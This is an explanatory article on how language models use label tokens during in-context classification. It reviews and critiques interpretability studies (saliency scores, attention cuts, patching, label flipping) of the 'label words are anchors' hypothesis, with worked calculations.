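# How label tokens work inside language models during in-context classification

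## In-context classification and the ways its labels can be changed

A language model performs in-context classification when it sorts texts into classes using only a few labelled examples in its prompt. The user writes some texts with their classes, adds a new text without one, and lets the model continue. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change, so it can draw on the examples only while processing that prompt. Classification is the simplest case of in-context learning, the broader ability of language models to pick up a task from examples.

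The class labels are usually ordinary words such as "positive" and "negative". These words already have a meaning for the model from pretraining, the first stage of training on general text. The prompt then pairs them with examples. When the pairings match the words' meanings, researchers can't tell from the answers whether the model relied on the meanings or the pairings. They therefore change the labels so that the pairings no longer match the meanings.

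### A prompt and its parts

A small sentiment task with four examples looks like this:

```
Review: a warm and funny film
Label: positive
Review: two hours I will never get back
Label: negative
Review: the whole cast is a delight
Label: positive
Review: dull from start to finish
Label: negative
Review: I would happily watch it again
Label:
```

Each review with its label is a demonstration, and the last, unlabeled review is the query. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The token for a demonstration's label is the label token, and its place in the prompt is the label position.

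At every position the model outputs a probability for each token that might come next, so it predicts each label at the token just before that label, here the colon in "Label:". *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2024) calls this the forerunner token. The final colon, which has no label after it yet, is the answer position. The model's classification of the query is whichever of the two label tokens is more probable there.

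Prompt layouts and the number of demonstrations vary between papers. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) puts an arrow between sentence and label, which makes the arrow the forerunner token, and uses up to twelve demonstrations. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023) uses "Input:" and "Output:" and normally gives sixteen demonstrations for each class.

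### What a label position can hold

The models in most of these experiments are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position, called the residual stream. This vector starts as a representation of the token and passes through a stack of layers (36 in Qwen3-4B, one of the models that Gao and Gao study). Each layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at any depth as the sum of the token's starting representation and the outputs of all earlier layers. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The vector is also long enough to hold several pieces of information at once, such as which word a label is and what sort of review came before it.

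Information moves between positions by attention. Each layer contains a number of attention heads that work in parallel. At the position it is updating, a head computes a query vector q. From each position j that it can draw on, it takes a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The match between q and the key decides how much weight position j receives:

weight on j = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) ÷ the sum of exp(q·kₘ / √d) over all available positions m

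Here d is the dimension of the key vectors. The head takes the weighted sum of the values, transforms it, and writes the result into the residual stream at its own position. So the key governs how much attention a position gets, and the value is what the head copies from it. (An attention head's query vector is different from the query at the end of the prompt, though the field uses the same word for both.) Each layer also has an MLP, which processes each position separately and moves no information between them.

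Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, which limits what a label position can contain. The first "positive" in the example can hold information about "a warm and funny film" and about the word "positive", but none about the second review. The fourth label can hold information about all four reviews. No label position can hold information about the query, so the vector at each label would be identical if the prompt ended with different text. The model can therefore compare the query with the demonstrations only from the query onward, by attending back to the earlier positions.

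The colon before a label has the same limit. When the model processes the first "Label:", the word "positive" has not yet occurred, so the colon can hold a summary of the review but not its pairing with the label. The label position is the earliest place where the model can combine a review with its label. This makes it somewhat plausible at first that label words are anchors that gather information from the demonstrations, as Wang and colleagues proposed in 2023. But every later position could hold the same pairing, and the architecture does not determine which positions a trained model uses.

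### Margin, patching and ablation

The margin is the log-probability of the label that the demonstrations call for minus that of the other label, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm). Suppose the demonstrations call for "positive", and at the answer position the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.74 and "negative" 0.10, with the rest going to other tokens. The ratio is 7.4, so the margin is about 2 nats. A margin of zero means that both labels are equally probable. Accuracy is less sensitive than the margin because it changes only when the margin crosses zero. An experiment that cut a margin from 4 nats to 1 would not change accuracy.

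Activation patching copies an internal activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another, to measure how much of the difference in output that activation accounts for. Suppose changing "happily" to "never" in the query moves the margin in favour of "positive" from +2 to −1 nats. The experimenter reruns the original prompt but replaces one attention head's output with its output from the "never" run. If the margin drops from +2 to +0.5, that head's output accounts for 1.5 of the 3 nats, or half the effect.

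A patch can also succeed for reasons unrelated to what the model learned. If two prompts differ only in their label tokens, copying the keys and values at those positions from one run into the other at every layer makes all other positions compute exactly what they did in the run the keys and values were copied from. This happens because the other positions start from identical tokens and receive nothing from the label positions except keys and values. Gao and Gao prove that the answer then changes completely even in a transformer with random weights. Patches of label positions are informative when they are partial, for example when they cover only a few layers or copy the values without the keys.

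Ablation removes a component's output, or replaces it with an average, to see what depends on it. If removing ten heads lowers the margin from 2 nats to 1.3, those heads contributed 0.7 nats, provided that removing ten random heads from the same layers lowers it much less. Cho and colleagues instead ablate connections, by blocking attention from one kind of token to another. The result can depend on the choice of replacement. When Gao and Gao kept 67 selected heads at the answer position and replaced the output of all the others with averages from ordinary text, the selected heads did no better than a random set of the same size. The selected heads did better than the random set when the averages came from prompts of the same kind.

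### Four kinds of label

The example prompt can carry natural, random, flipped or unrelated labels, with every review left as it is:

| Review | Natural | Random | Flipped | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a warm and funny film | positive | positive | negative | foo |
| two hours I will never get back | negative | positive | positive | bar |
| the whole cast is a delight | positive | negative | negative | foo |
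| dull from start to finish | negative | negative | positive | bar |
| *Label the demonstrations call for after "I would happily watch it again"* | positive | none | negative | foo |

Random and flipped labels are easy to confuse because both put wrong labels in the prompt. Flipped labels are wrong every time, so they follow a consistent rule and are as informative as correct ones, while random labels follow no rule. In a two-class task, random labels are wrong about half the time, which puts them midway between natural and flipped labels. Wei and colleagues cover this range by flipping a growing share of the labels. The distinction is less clear in very short prompts. With four demonstrations, random labels will be all correct or all flipped one time in eight. With the 32 demonstrations that Wei and colleagues use in a two-class task, this practically never happens.

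Replacing the labels with unrelated ones removes their meaning without contradicting it, though some replacements are less unrelated than others. Wei and colleagues point out that "1" is often associated with positive things and "0" with negative ones, and they check for this by running the task with the two numerals swapped.

Other parts of the prompt can also convey the labels' original meaning. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) begins each sentiment prompt with an instruction to classify the review as POS or NEG, and keeps it when the demonstrations have flipped labels. The demonstrations then contradict the instruction as well as the meaning of the words, so a model that sticks to the original labels may be following the instruction.

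### Two accounts and what they predict

On one account, the label is a concept the model already has from pretraining. The demonstrations show that the task is sentiment classification and that the answer should be "positive" or "negative", and the model then classifies the query much as it would have without them. On the rival account, the label is an arbitrary symbol for whatever kind of text it follows in the prompt, so "foo" would work as well as "positive". Wei and colleagues draw roughly this contrast between semantic priors and input–label mappings, and Krishna Kumar draws it between prior refinement and task learning.

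Both accounts had evidence behind them when Wei and colleagues tested them. They cite Min and colleagues' 2022 finding that random labels barely lower accuracy, which is hard to explain if the pairing of inputs and labels matters. They also cite work on small transformers that learned numerical tasks, such as linear regression, from examples in the prompt. These transformers had no language pretraining, so they could not rely on word meanings.

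The accounts make different predictions in their pure forms. The figures below are for a hypothetical balanced two-class task in which the model is 90% accurate with natural labels and sees enough demonstrations to make the pairing clear.

| Labels in the demonstrations | Label is a known concept | Label is a symbol defined by the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 90% | 90% |
| Random | about 90%, since the pairing is ignored | about 50%, since there is no pairing to learn |
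| Flipped | about 90%, with the original labels | about 10%, with the labels exchanged |
| Unrelated | about 50%, since "foo" means nothing here | about 90%, since the pairing is intact |

Ordinary benchmarks measure performance with natural labels, and good results there favour neither side. Poor results with unrelated labels are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that learns pairings may have needed more demonstrations. Flipped labels give the sharpest test because the two predictions lie at opposite ends of the scale.

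### Reading an accuracy on flipped labels

Accuracy on a flipped prompt, such as the 10% in the table, means agreement with the original, correct labels, as in the main experiments of Wei and colleagues. A low score is therefore a sign that the model followed the prompt. For example, a model that gets 80% with natural labels, and swaps every answer when the labels are flipped, gets 20% on the flipped prompts. The margin is measured relative to the label that the demonstrations call for, so a model that follows flipped labels has a positive margin but a low accuracy.

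Some papers, including *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), score against the flipped labels instead, so a high score means that the model followed the prompt. Wei and colleagues switch to this scoring in an appendix. Subtracting one score from 100% gives the other only if every answer is one of the two labels, and small models occasionally produce something else.

Krishna Kumar leaves such stray answers out, so his figures do add up to 100%. On SST-2, a standard set of film-review excerpts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% with eight natural demonstrations and 47.4% with eight flipped ones, so the other 52.6% of its answers in the flipped case matched the flipped labels. He also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero and treats it as decisive evidence that models of this size cannot take on a reversed meaning. But the rate counts only answers that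 match both the original label and the flipped label, which is impossible, so it would be zero even for a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly.

The 47.4% fits neither column of the table. Both accounts can be partly true of one model, since the demonstrations can favour one label while the meaning of the label words favours the other. Gao and Gao separate the two contributions by giving the same prompt natural and flipped labels. Suppose the margin is 5 nats with natural labels and 1 nat with flipped labels. R, the part that follows the demonstrations, is half the sum of the margins, or 3 nats. P, the part that follows the meaning of the label words, is half their difference, or 2 nats. P adds to R when the labels are natural (3 + 2 = 5) and is subtracted from it when they are flipped (3 − 2 = 1). This model appears to treat labels as symbols if judged by its answers to flipped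 prompts, but two fifths of its margin on natural prompts comes from the meaning of the words. R and P were about equal in the three models of three to four billion parameters that Gao and Gao examined.

The split into R and P assumes that the demonstrations have equally strong influence in both prompts. If contradictory labels also weaken that influence, part of the loss is included in P. A flipped margin near zero could therefore come from two strong influences that cancel, or from a prompt so confusing that neither has much effect. R and P alone are not enough to tell which of these happened.

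## The hypothesis that label words collect information from the examples

The architecture lets a label position combine a review with its label, but a trained model need not use it that way. *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that models do. Its hypothesis is that label words gather information from the demonstrations in the shallow layers, those nearer the input, and that the model extracts this information from the label words in the deep layers to make its prediction. In GPT2-XL, the paper's main model, the "deep" layers are the entire second half, layers 25 to 48 of 48.

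The researchers used GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), partly because it suited their hardware, and added GPT-J (6 billion) for some of the tests. The tasks were SST-2 (film reviews, two classes), TREC (questions sorted by answer type, six classes), AGNews (news topics, four classes) and EmoContext (emotions in dialogues, four classes). Each prompt contained one demonstration per class. The researchers sampled 1,000 test items, although TREC's test set has only 500, and averaged the results over five random seeds. Two demonstrations per class gave similar results.

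GPT2-XL did poorly on these tasks, scoring 61% on SST-2, where guessing gives 50%, and 15% on EmoContext, where guessing gives 25%. So some of the experiments show how the model works when it is failing at the task.

### Saliency scores

Wang and colleagues began by estimating which attention weights matter to the answer. For each pair of positions in a layer they computed a saliency score, which is the attention weight times the gradient of the loss:

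I(i, j) = | Σₕ Aₕ(i, j) × ∂L/∂Aₕ(i, j) |

Aₕ(i, j) is the weight that head h at position i gives to position j. L is the loss, here the negative log-probability of the correct label, and the sum runs over the heads of the layer. The gradient measures how fast the loss changes with the weight, so the product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight dropped to zero. With a single head, a weight of 0.3 and a gradient of −2, the score is 0.6, so removing that attention should raise the loss by about 0.6 nats. The estimate is inexact because the loss is not a linear function of the weight. The absolute value removes the sign, so attention that pushes the model away from the correct label can score as high as attention that helps.

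They then took three averages in each layer. Below, p₁ to p_C are the label positions and q is the answer position.

- S_wp = the mean of I(pₖ, j) over every label position pₖ and every earlier position j. It measures the flow from the preceding text into the label words.
- S_pq = the mean of I(q, pₖ) over the label positions. It measures the flow from the label words to the answer position.
- S_ww = the mean of I(i, j) over all other pairs in which j comes before i. It serves as the baseline.

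In the shallow layers, S_wp was high and S_pq was low. Deeper in the model, S_pq became the largest of the three, and both S_wp and S_pq were usually above S_ww. This pattern held on all four datasets and led to the hypothesis.

Part of the pattern would appear in any transformer, though, because the loss depends only on the output at the answer position. In the last layer, information that a label position takes from earlier text changes only that position's vector, and no later layer can carry the change to the answer position. The gradient there is zero, so S_wp is zero too. Nearly all the pairs in S_ww also have zero saliency, because they do not end at the answer position. An SST-2 prompt in this set-up has about 37 tokens and therefore 666 pairs, of which 36 end at the answer position. Even if the label words were not special and those 36 pairs all had the same saliency in the last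 layer, S_pq would be about 19 times S_ww.

It is fairer to compare label words with the other positions that the answer position can attend to. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) did this in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, using LLaMA-7B on two tasks, naming capitals and sorting random strings into short (0) and long (1). In layer 14, which they took as representative of the middle layers, the highest scores in both tasks were between the demonstrations' answers and the last token of the prompt. So the averaging alone doesn't explain the prominence of label positions. But the scores are still estimates, and they don't show what information the attention carries.

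### Cutting label words off from the earlier text

To test the first half of the hypothesis, Wang and colleagues set the attention from each label position to all earlier positions to zero, in either the first five or the last five layers. In those layers, a label position could attend only to itself. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen non-label words.

Two metrics measure the effect of the cut. Label loyalty is how often the model gives the same label as before the cut. Word loyalty compares the model's five most probable next words before and after the cut. It is the number of words that appear on both lists divided by the number that appear on at least one. Both metrics measure agreement with the intact model, whether or not the intact model was right.

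Cutting off the label words in the first five layers changed the output considerably in both models. Making the same cut in the last five layers had little effect, as did cutting off random words. Varying the number of layers did not change this pattern.

Unlike the saliency scores, this is causal evidence. It shows that label positions depend on something from the earlier text in the first layers, but not whether that is the content of the review, merely the fact that a label belongs there, or something else. One AGNews item in the paper's appendix points to the label's place mattering, because the cut removed the prediction of a topic word without changing which label was most probable. Before the cut, the five most probable next words were "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human". After it, they were a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A". "World" was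 still the most probable of the four labels, so label loyalty is unchanged, while word loyalty is zero.

The lack of effect in the last five layers is weak evidence that gathering has finished by then, because a label position's vector can influence the answer only through the few layers that remain. Earlier tokens in general also seem to matter less at that depth. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) reports that changes to their hidden states have far less impact in the top 30–50% of a model's layers. It did not single out label words, so the drop in impact is probably not specific to them.

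Wang and colleagues repeated the test with the unrelated labels "A" and "B". GPT2-XL and GPT-J did about as well as guessing with these labels, so they used LLaMA-33B on SST-2 with eight demonstrations per class, which reached 83.0%. The cut again had the largest effect at label words in the first five layers. This version is more informative than the main one because "A" and "B" have no connection to sentiment, so the model could reach 83% only by using the pairings in the prompt. But the test used only one model and one dataset, and the cut could still have disrupted the format as well as the pairings.

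### Attention to a label word and the model's answer

The second half of the hypothesis concerns the answer position. For each test item, Wang and colleagues summed the attention from the answer position to each label word over the heads of a layer, and checked how well it predicted the label the model gave. They measured this with AUC-ROC, which for a given label is the probability that the label gets more attention in a random item where the model chose it than in a random item where the model did not. A value of 0.5 means no relation and 1 means perfect prediction.

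In the deep layers of both models the score came close to 0.8, averaged over the four datasets. To show where the relation builds up, they defined a cumulative measure for a model with N layers:

R_l = Σ (AUCᵢ − 0.5) over layers 1 to l ÷ Σ (AUCᵢ − 0.5) over layers 1 to N

R_l is unrelated to R, the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations. If a four-layer model had scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, R₃ would be 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 40%. R_l was negligible in the shallow layers of GPT2-XL and GPT-J and rose mainly in the middle and deep layers.

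R_l adds up correlations, so Wang and colleagues go too far when they read it as the share of the prediction that the first l layers contribute. If attention in two layers reflects the same earlier computation, both layers add to the total. The attention may also result from the decision instead of producing it. The answer position could already hold the answer by the deep layers, and heads that attend to the matching label word would then give a high AUC-ROC even if what they copied didn't affect the prediction. *Maintaining Informative Coherence* (2024) cites earlier work showing that raw attention weights can be unreliable explanations of a model's decisions. Summing the weights over heads makes them harder to interpret here, because some heads lower a label's score, as Gao and Gao later found.

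The direct test is to cut the attention from the answer position to the label words. Wang and colleagues did not do this, but Cho and colleagues did in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, using Llama 3 8B with four demonstrations on six datasets. Accuracy fell by 10.2 points from 68.6%, compared with 0.1 points when they cut the same number of random connections. This is causal evidence, in a newer model, that the second half of the hypothesis is at least partly right. Removing the demonstrations lowered accuracy by 17.9 points, so the cut removed a little over half of their benefit. The rest must reach the answer position some other way, possibly from the label words through the text of the query, which the cut did not block.

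### Re-weighting the label words

Wang and colleagues also built three applications on the hypothesis and treated their success as further confirmation. The first treats attention to the label words as a classifier, in which the probability of label i is roughly the attention weight Aᵢ that it gets from the answer position. Let x be a head's query vector at the answer position divided by √d, and kᵢ the key at label i. The denominator in the attention formula is the same for every label, so it cancels when one weight is divided by another. Taking the last label, C, as the reference gives

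log(Aᵢ / A_C) = x·(kᵢ − k_C)

This has the form of logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, with x as the item's features and kᵢ − k_C as the coefficients. Logistic regression normally also has an intercept, a constant that makes a class more or less likely for every item. Wang and colleagues added an intercept bᵢ, which is equivalent to multiplying Aᵢ by exp(bᵢ). They learned a separate bᵢ for each label word in every head and layer, using gradient descent on four extra labelled examples per class.

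| Accuracy of GPT2-XL (%) | SST-2 | TREC | AGNews | EmoContext | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration per class | 61.28 | 57.56 | 73.32 | 15.44 | 51.90 |
| Five per class (three on AGNews) | 64.75 | 60.40 | 52.52 | 9.80 | 46.87 |
| One per class, re-weighted | 90.07 | 60.92 | 81.94 | 41.64 | 68.64 |

The reported average gain of 16.7% is in percentage points, and it equals nearly a third of the starting accuracy. More than four fifths of the gain comes from SST-2 and EmoContext.

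In the second row of the table, the ordinary method gets the same extra examples as demonstrations, and its average falls. This controls for the additional data but not for the training. To control for the training, one could train a similar number of parameters elsewhere in the model, or learn a simple correction to the labels' output probabilities. Few-shot prompts are known to make models favour one label regardless of the input, and an intercept corrects that kind of bias. The gain shows that intervening on attention to the label words is effective, but the method could work equally well if the label positions held only the identity of their labels and nothing about the demonstrations.

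### Replacing the demonstrations with stored vectors

The second application bears more directly on what label positions hold. Their vectors are the same for every query, so the model can compute them once and reuse them. Wang and colleagues stored the vectors of the label words at every layer and put them in front of each new query in place of the demonstrations. This failed with the label words alone, because the model gave common words such as "the" a higher probability than any label, so they also kept the vectors of the formatting tokens ("Review:", "Sentiment:").

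They compared this with two equally short alternatives. One used the formatting and label words as plain text, without the reviews. The other kept the formatting vectors but replaced the label-word vectors with those of randomly chosen non-label words. For a harder comparison, they also drew 20 such random sets and reported the one with the highest label loyalty. The figures are percentages averaged over the four datasets.

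| In place of the demonstrations | GPT2-XL: accuracy | Label loyalty | Word loyalty | GPT-J: accuracy | Label loyalty | Word loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaced | 51.90 | 100 | 100 | 56.82 | 100 | 100 |
| Formatting and labels as text | 38.77 | 51.05 | 36.65 | 40.83 | 53.45 | 43.85 |
| Formatting and random vectors | 39.96 | 48.96 | 5.59 | 31.51 | 49.03 | 2.16 |
| Best of 20 random sets | 41.72 | 57.52 | 4.49 | 52.34 | 71.10 | 11.36 |
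| Formatting and label vectors | 45.04 | 79.47 | 62.17 | 55.59 | 89.06 | 75.04 |

Compression made the models about 1.8 times faster on average. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 times for GPT2-XL on SST-2, where the demonstrations are short, to 2.9 times for GPT-J on AGNews, where they are long. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points for GPT-J according to the table, though the paper's text gives 1.5. It fell by 6.9 points for GPT2-XL, more than half of the accuracy that the full demonstrations add over the plain text.

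The stored vectors beat the plain text in both models, by 6 and 15 points. The words are the same in both conditions, so the vectors must contain information the model took from the reviews. This is the paper's best support for the first half of the hypothesis. It is less certain how much of this is due to the label words themselves. The formatting tokens include the colon just before each label, which can also hold information about the review, and in GPT-J the best random set came within about 3 points of the label words' accuracy. Label words have a much larger lead in word loyalty. But even the plain text does better than the random vectors on that measure, so much of the lead may come from the labels showing the model which words count as answers.

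*Anchor-based Large Language Models* (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to condense text into designated anchor tokens. Keeping only those tokens' keys and values from the demonstrations lowered average accuracy by about 1.5%. The result shows that a model can learn to condense demonstrations this way, but it is not evidence that ordinary models already do, because the training created the anchors.

### Confusions between classes

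If two label words have similar keys, the answer position will give them similar attention, and the model should tend to confuse the two classes. Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT2-XL on TREC. They projected the keys onto the ten directions in which the query vectors at the answer position vary most, and scaled each component by the amount of variation. Then they measured the distance between the keys of each pair of labels and divided it by the largest distance, so that 0 means the greatest expected confusion. They measured the actual confusion with AUC-ROC, based on how well the model's probabilities for two classes separate the items belonging to them.

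The smallest distance was between "Description" and "Entity", the pair the model also confused most. The method did reasonably well on two other easily confused pairs, "Entity" with "Abbreviation" and "Description" with "Abbreviation". Wang and colleagues compare distance and confusion across the 15 pairs formed by the six classes by eye, on heat maps, and don't report a correlation coefficient. The keys may also be close because the words "Description" and "Entity" are close in meaning. Testing this would require changing the demonstrations while keeping the label words, and checking whether the distances and errors change together.

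### Later evidence on other models

Wang and colleagues studied only classification, did not look at prompts with step-by-step reasoning, and worked mainly with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They acknowledged these limits and called for replications on larger models.

Several groups have reused these saliency averages. *Visual In-Context Learning for Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that in a model that handles images, information also flows into label words early and from them to the answer position later. The pattern seems to depend on how a model was trained. In *GNNavi* (2024), full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights, made the flow from label words to the last token hard to distinguish from the remaining flow. *METER* (2026) uses the measure to trace flow from evidence to answer options in causal-reasoning questions, so it does not test the claim about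 label words.

Interventions provide stronger evidence than saliency scores, and Zheng and colleagues used both. They gave LLaMA-7B prompts whose demonstrations paired strings with random answers, then replaced the vectors at the label positions with vectors from a prompt with real demonstrations. In the middle layers, this restored much of the accuracy. On one version of the string-length task, the model reached 66%, compared with 78% for real demonstrations and 50% for guessing. The label positions in this task must hold information about the strings, since a list of zeros and ones does not reveal the rule. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) used causal interventions on five tasks in Gemma-2 2B and found a similar order, in which lower layers build a representation of each demonstration and higher layers combine these to identify the task. They also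 found that earlier demonstrations shape the representations of later ones, to a degree that varies between tasks.

Other results suggest that label words don't collect all the information from the examples. When Cho and colleagues cut the attention from each label to its forerunner token in every layer of Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell by only 3.4 points, compared with 0.2 points when they cut random connections. The cut to the forerunner token was narrower than Wang and colleagues' cut and still let the label attend to the review itself.

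In *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) restricted which tokens the query could attend to but always left the label words visible. When they hid the template tokens, such as "Answer:", the average accuracy of Llama 2 7B on six datasets fell from 70.7% to 37.9%, about the level it reached without demonstrations. Hiding the content words of the demonstrations lowered accuracy by only 3.8 points. On AGNews the model scored 0.9% without the template tokens, so it had evidently stopped producing labels. This fits Wang and colleagues' own finding that label vectors fail without formatting vectors. Newer models may depend less on the template tokens. Gemma 3 4B still averaged 81% on three datasets with the template tokens hidden, compared with 86% with the content words hidden.

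The proposed timing also needs revising. Gao and Gao found that in the 36-layer Qwen3-4B, the heads that write a sentence's class into its label position are in layers 10 to 23, and the values at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 carry 86% of the effect of exchanging the labels. Gathering still comes before extraction, as Wang and colleagues proposed, but it happens in the middle layers. If GPT2-XL and GPT-J work the same way, cutting off the label words in the first five layers did not block the transfer of the class. It may instead have removed information about the format, or something a label position needs before later heads can write the class to it.

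## What a label position stores and how it gets there

Suppose a demonstration pairs the review "two hours I will never get back" with the label "negative". No single word marks the review as negative, so the model has to process the whole sentence before it can store the review's class next to the label. Cho and colleagues divide the work into three steps. The model encodes each text at the forerunner token, which is the token just before the label, then merges that encoding into the label token, and at the end of the prompt retrieves the labels whose texts resemble the query. What a label position stores depends on the first two steps.

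The experiments used Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Falcon (7 and 40 billion) on six sentence-classification datasets, with four demonstrations per prompt. Most of the reported measurements come from Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers.

### Encoding the text at the forerunner token

To find the position that best represents a text, Cho and colleagues compared the model's vectors with those of BGE M3, a separate model built to turn sentences into vectors. The two models' vectors have unrelated axes, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. Kernel alignment instead compares which texts have similar vectors in each model. For each text, it lists the nearest neighbours in each model, meaning the texts with the most similar vectors, and measures how much the two lists overlap. If each model lists ten neighbours for a review and four appear on both lists, the overlap is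 0.4. The score is the average overlap over all texts.

The forerunner token scored highest, with a score that rose over roughly the first 28 layers and then stayed high. The label words scored lower, and Cho and colleagues present this as a correction to the idea that the model collects the demonstrations at the label words. But a low score at a label position is hard to interpret. The vector there also represents the label word, which makes the vectors for all texts with that label similar, however different their wording. This would change a vector's neighbours even if the position held a full copy of the text.

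Cho and colleagues also tested whether a simple rule could recover a text's class from these vectors. They averaged the vectors of each class over 256 held-out texts, which gave one average, or centroid, per class, and assigned each new text to the nearest centroid. For two classes with centroids μ₁ and μ₂, a vector h is nearer to μ₁ when

h·(μ₁ − μ₂) > (|μ₁|² − |μ₂|²) / 2

The left side is a dot product, the operation that attention uses to compare a query vector with a key. So if this classifier works, an attention head could in principle pick out the texts of one class. At layer 34 of Llama 3 70B, the classifier labelled 84% of the texts correctly, compared with 66% for the model's own answers. The comparison favours the classifier because it learned from 256 labelled texts, while the model had four.

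Earlier demonstrations also affect the encoding. Kernel alignment improved as the number of demonstrations grew. With no demonstrations, the model encoded texts to which it gave a low probability worse than ordinary ones, but this difference disappeared with eight demonstrations. A text's position also affects its encoding. Forerunner vectors resemble each other more when they are close together in the prompt, even if their texts differ.

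These measurements show what information is present, but testing whether the model needs it requires an intervention. In Llama 3 8B, Cho and colleagues blocked attention from each demonstration's forerunner token to that demonstration's text in every layer. Accuracy fell by 30.6 points to 38%, compared with a drop of 1.6 points when they cut the same number of random connections. The model reached 51% with no demonstrations, so the cut made the demonstrations harmful, perhaps because the model then saw labels following texts that it could not take into account. The 30.6-point drop is evidence that the forerunner's encoding matters, but it overstates how much useful information the encoding supplies.

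### Copying the text to right and wrong labels

The encoding must next move from the colon to the label. Cho and colleagues counted a head as a forerunner token head if, at the label, it gave the forerunner token at least five times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly, which is at least 5% with 100 earlier tokens. They also measured kernel alignment between the forerunner's vector in one layer and the label's vector in the next, using the labels "A", "B" and "C" so that word meaning wouldn't affect the score. The alignment rose slowly, then jumped once the text encoding at the forerunner was complete. Forerunner token heads were also most common in those layers.

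Replacing the correct labels with wrong ones hardly changed the number of these heads. Ordinary tokens throughout the prompt also received information copied from the tokens before them. Cho and colleagues conclude that this copying is a general behaviour learned in pretraining that in-context learning happens to use. If so, the model can copy the review into a label word without identifying that word as a label.

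After copying, a label position holds information about both the text and the label. On two film-review datasets, the researchers trained a centroid classifier on forerunner vectors and applied it to label vectors. It recovered the review's class with high accuracy whether the label was right or wrong. A second classifier, trained on label vectors, recovered the label. A simple linear rule can extract either kind of information.

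The text's class and the label's meaning are not represented fully separately, though. The first classifier did better at correct labels than at the forerunner, and worse at wrong labels than at the forerunner. Cho and colleagues infer that the directions representing the class and the meaning overlap, so the word "positive" strengthens the representation of a good review's class and weakens that of a bad review's class.

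A toy calculation shows how this could protect a model from random labels. Suppose each label position scores +1 for a good review and −1 for a bad one, and the overlap adds 0.3 if the label is "positive" and subtracts 0.3 if it is "negative". When the query is a good review, each label position receives attention in proportion to the exponential of its score. The table gives the share of attention that goes to positions labelled "positive" in prompts with equal numbers of good and bad reviews.

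| Labels in the demonstrations | No overlap | Overlap of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 88% | 93% |
| Random, half of them wrong in each class | 50% | 65% |
| Flipped | 12% | 20% |

With random labels, a correctly labelled good review scores 1.3 and a mislabelled one 0.7, so the correct label wins. With flipped labels, every demonstration is weaker, but the flipped label still wins. An overlap of this size could explain why random labels do little harm, but not why a model still predicts the original labels when all of them are flipped. It would also count towards P in Gao and Gao's split of the margin, even though it acts through the demonstrations.

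The evidence for this account is the difference in classifier accuracy. Cho and colleagues did not test whether removing the overlap makes wrong labels do more damage. They also suggest that larger models are less robust to wrong labels because their longer vectors leave more room to keep text and label apart. This is plausible, but they did not measure the overlap in models of different sizes.

### Information stored outside the label words

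If tokens generally copy information from earlier tokens, positions other than the labels should also hold information about the demonstrations. Bai and colleagues tested this by dividing the prompt's tokens into template tokens ("Article:", "Answer:"), stopwords (such as "the" and punctuation) and content words. They call template tokens and stopwords performance-critical. Hiding the template tokens from the query nearly halved Llama 2 7B's accuracy, as the previous section described.

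The evidence for stopwords is weaker. Hiding them lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy by 2.5 points, less than the 3.8 points for hiding content words. In OpenLlama 3B, hiding stopwords had the larger effect, lowering accuracy by 9.9 points compared with 0.9 for content words. For Llama 2 7B, the reported accuracies for hiding stopwords and template tokens together are identical, to the decimal, to those for hiding template tokens alone on all four main datasets. Either the stopwords add nothing once the template is hidden, or one row of results repeats the other. The researchers also counted line breaks as both stopwords and template tokens, which further complicates the comparison.

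Content words still matter indirectly. Llama 7B scored 72.8% when the researchers hid the content words from the query but left them in the prompt, and 54.9% when they deleted them. The gap was 5.5 to 17.9 points across the four models tested, so information from the content words must reach the query through other positions. Bai and colleagues credit the template tokens and stopwords, but the label words were visible in both conditions and could have carried the same information.

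An experiment in an appendix to the full version of the paper comes closer to separating them. Bai and colleagues let the query attend to the demonstrations' template tokens, with or without the labels, on RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Hiding the labels lowered the accuracy of Llama 7B from 66.3% to 40.7%. Llama 33B lost much less, falling from 79.0% to 71.8%, and stayed well above the 58.1% it scored without demonstrations. In the larger model, much of the demonstrations' benefit was evidently available without direct attention to any label position.

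Bai and colleagues conclude that template tokens are anchors too. But their template tokens include the line breaks after each label and the words that introduce the next demonstration. These tokens come after the label, so unlike the colon before it, they can hold a copy of both the text and the label, possibly taken from the label position. The experiment therefore does not test whether the forerunner tokens are anchors in their own right, as keeping only the colons visible would.

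Template tokens may also help without storing anything about the demonstrations. When Bai and colleagues deleted them from the whole prompt, including the query, every model scored 0%. Restoring only the prompt's last token returned accuracy to its original level, which suggests that the models had lost the cue to give an answer. Llama 13B scored 49.3% when the same random strings replaced the template words in every demonstration, but 24.3% when the strings changed from one demonstration to the next. Bai and colleagues take this drop as a sign that information failed to build up at the template tokens, but a changing template could equally well make it harder for the model to recognise where a label is due.

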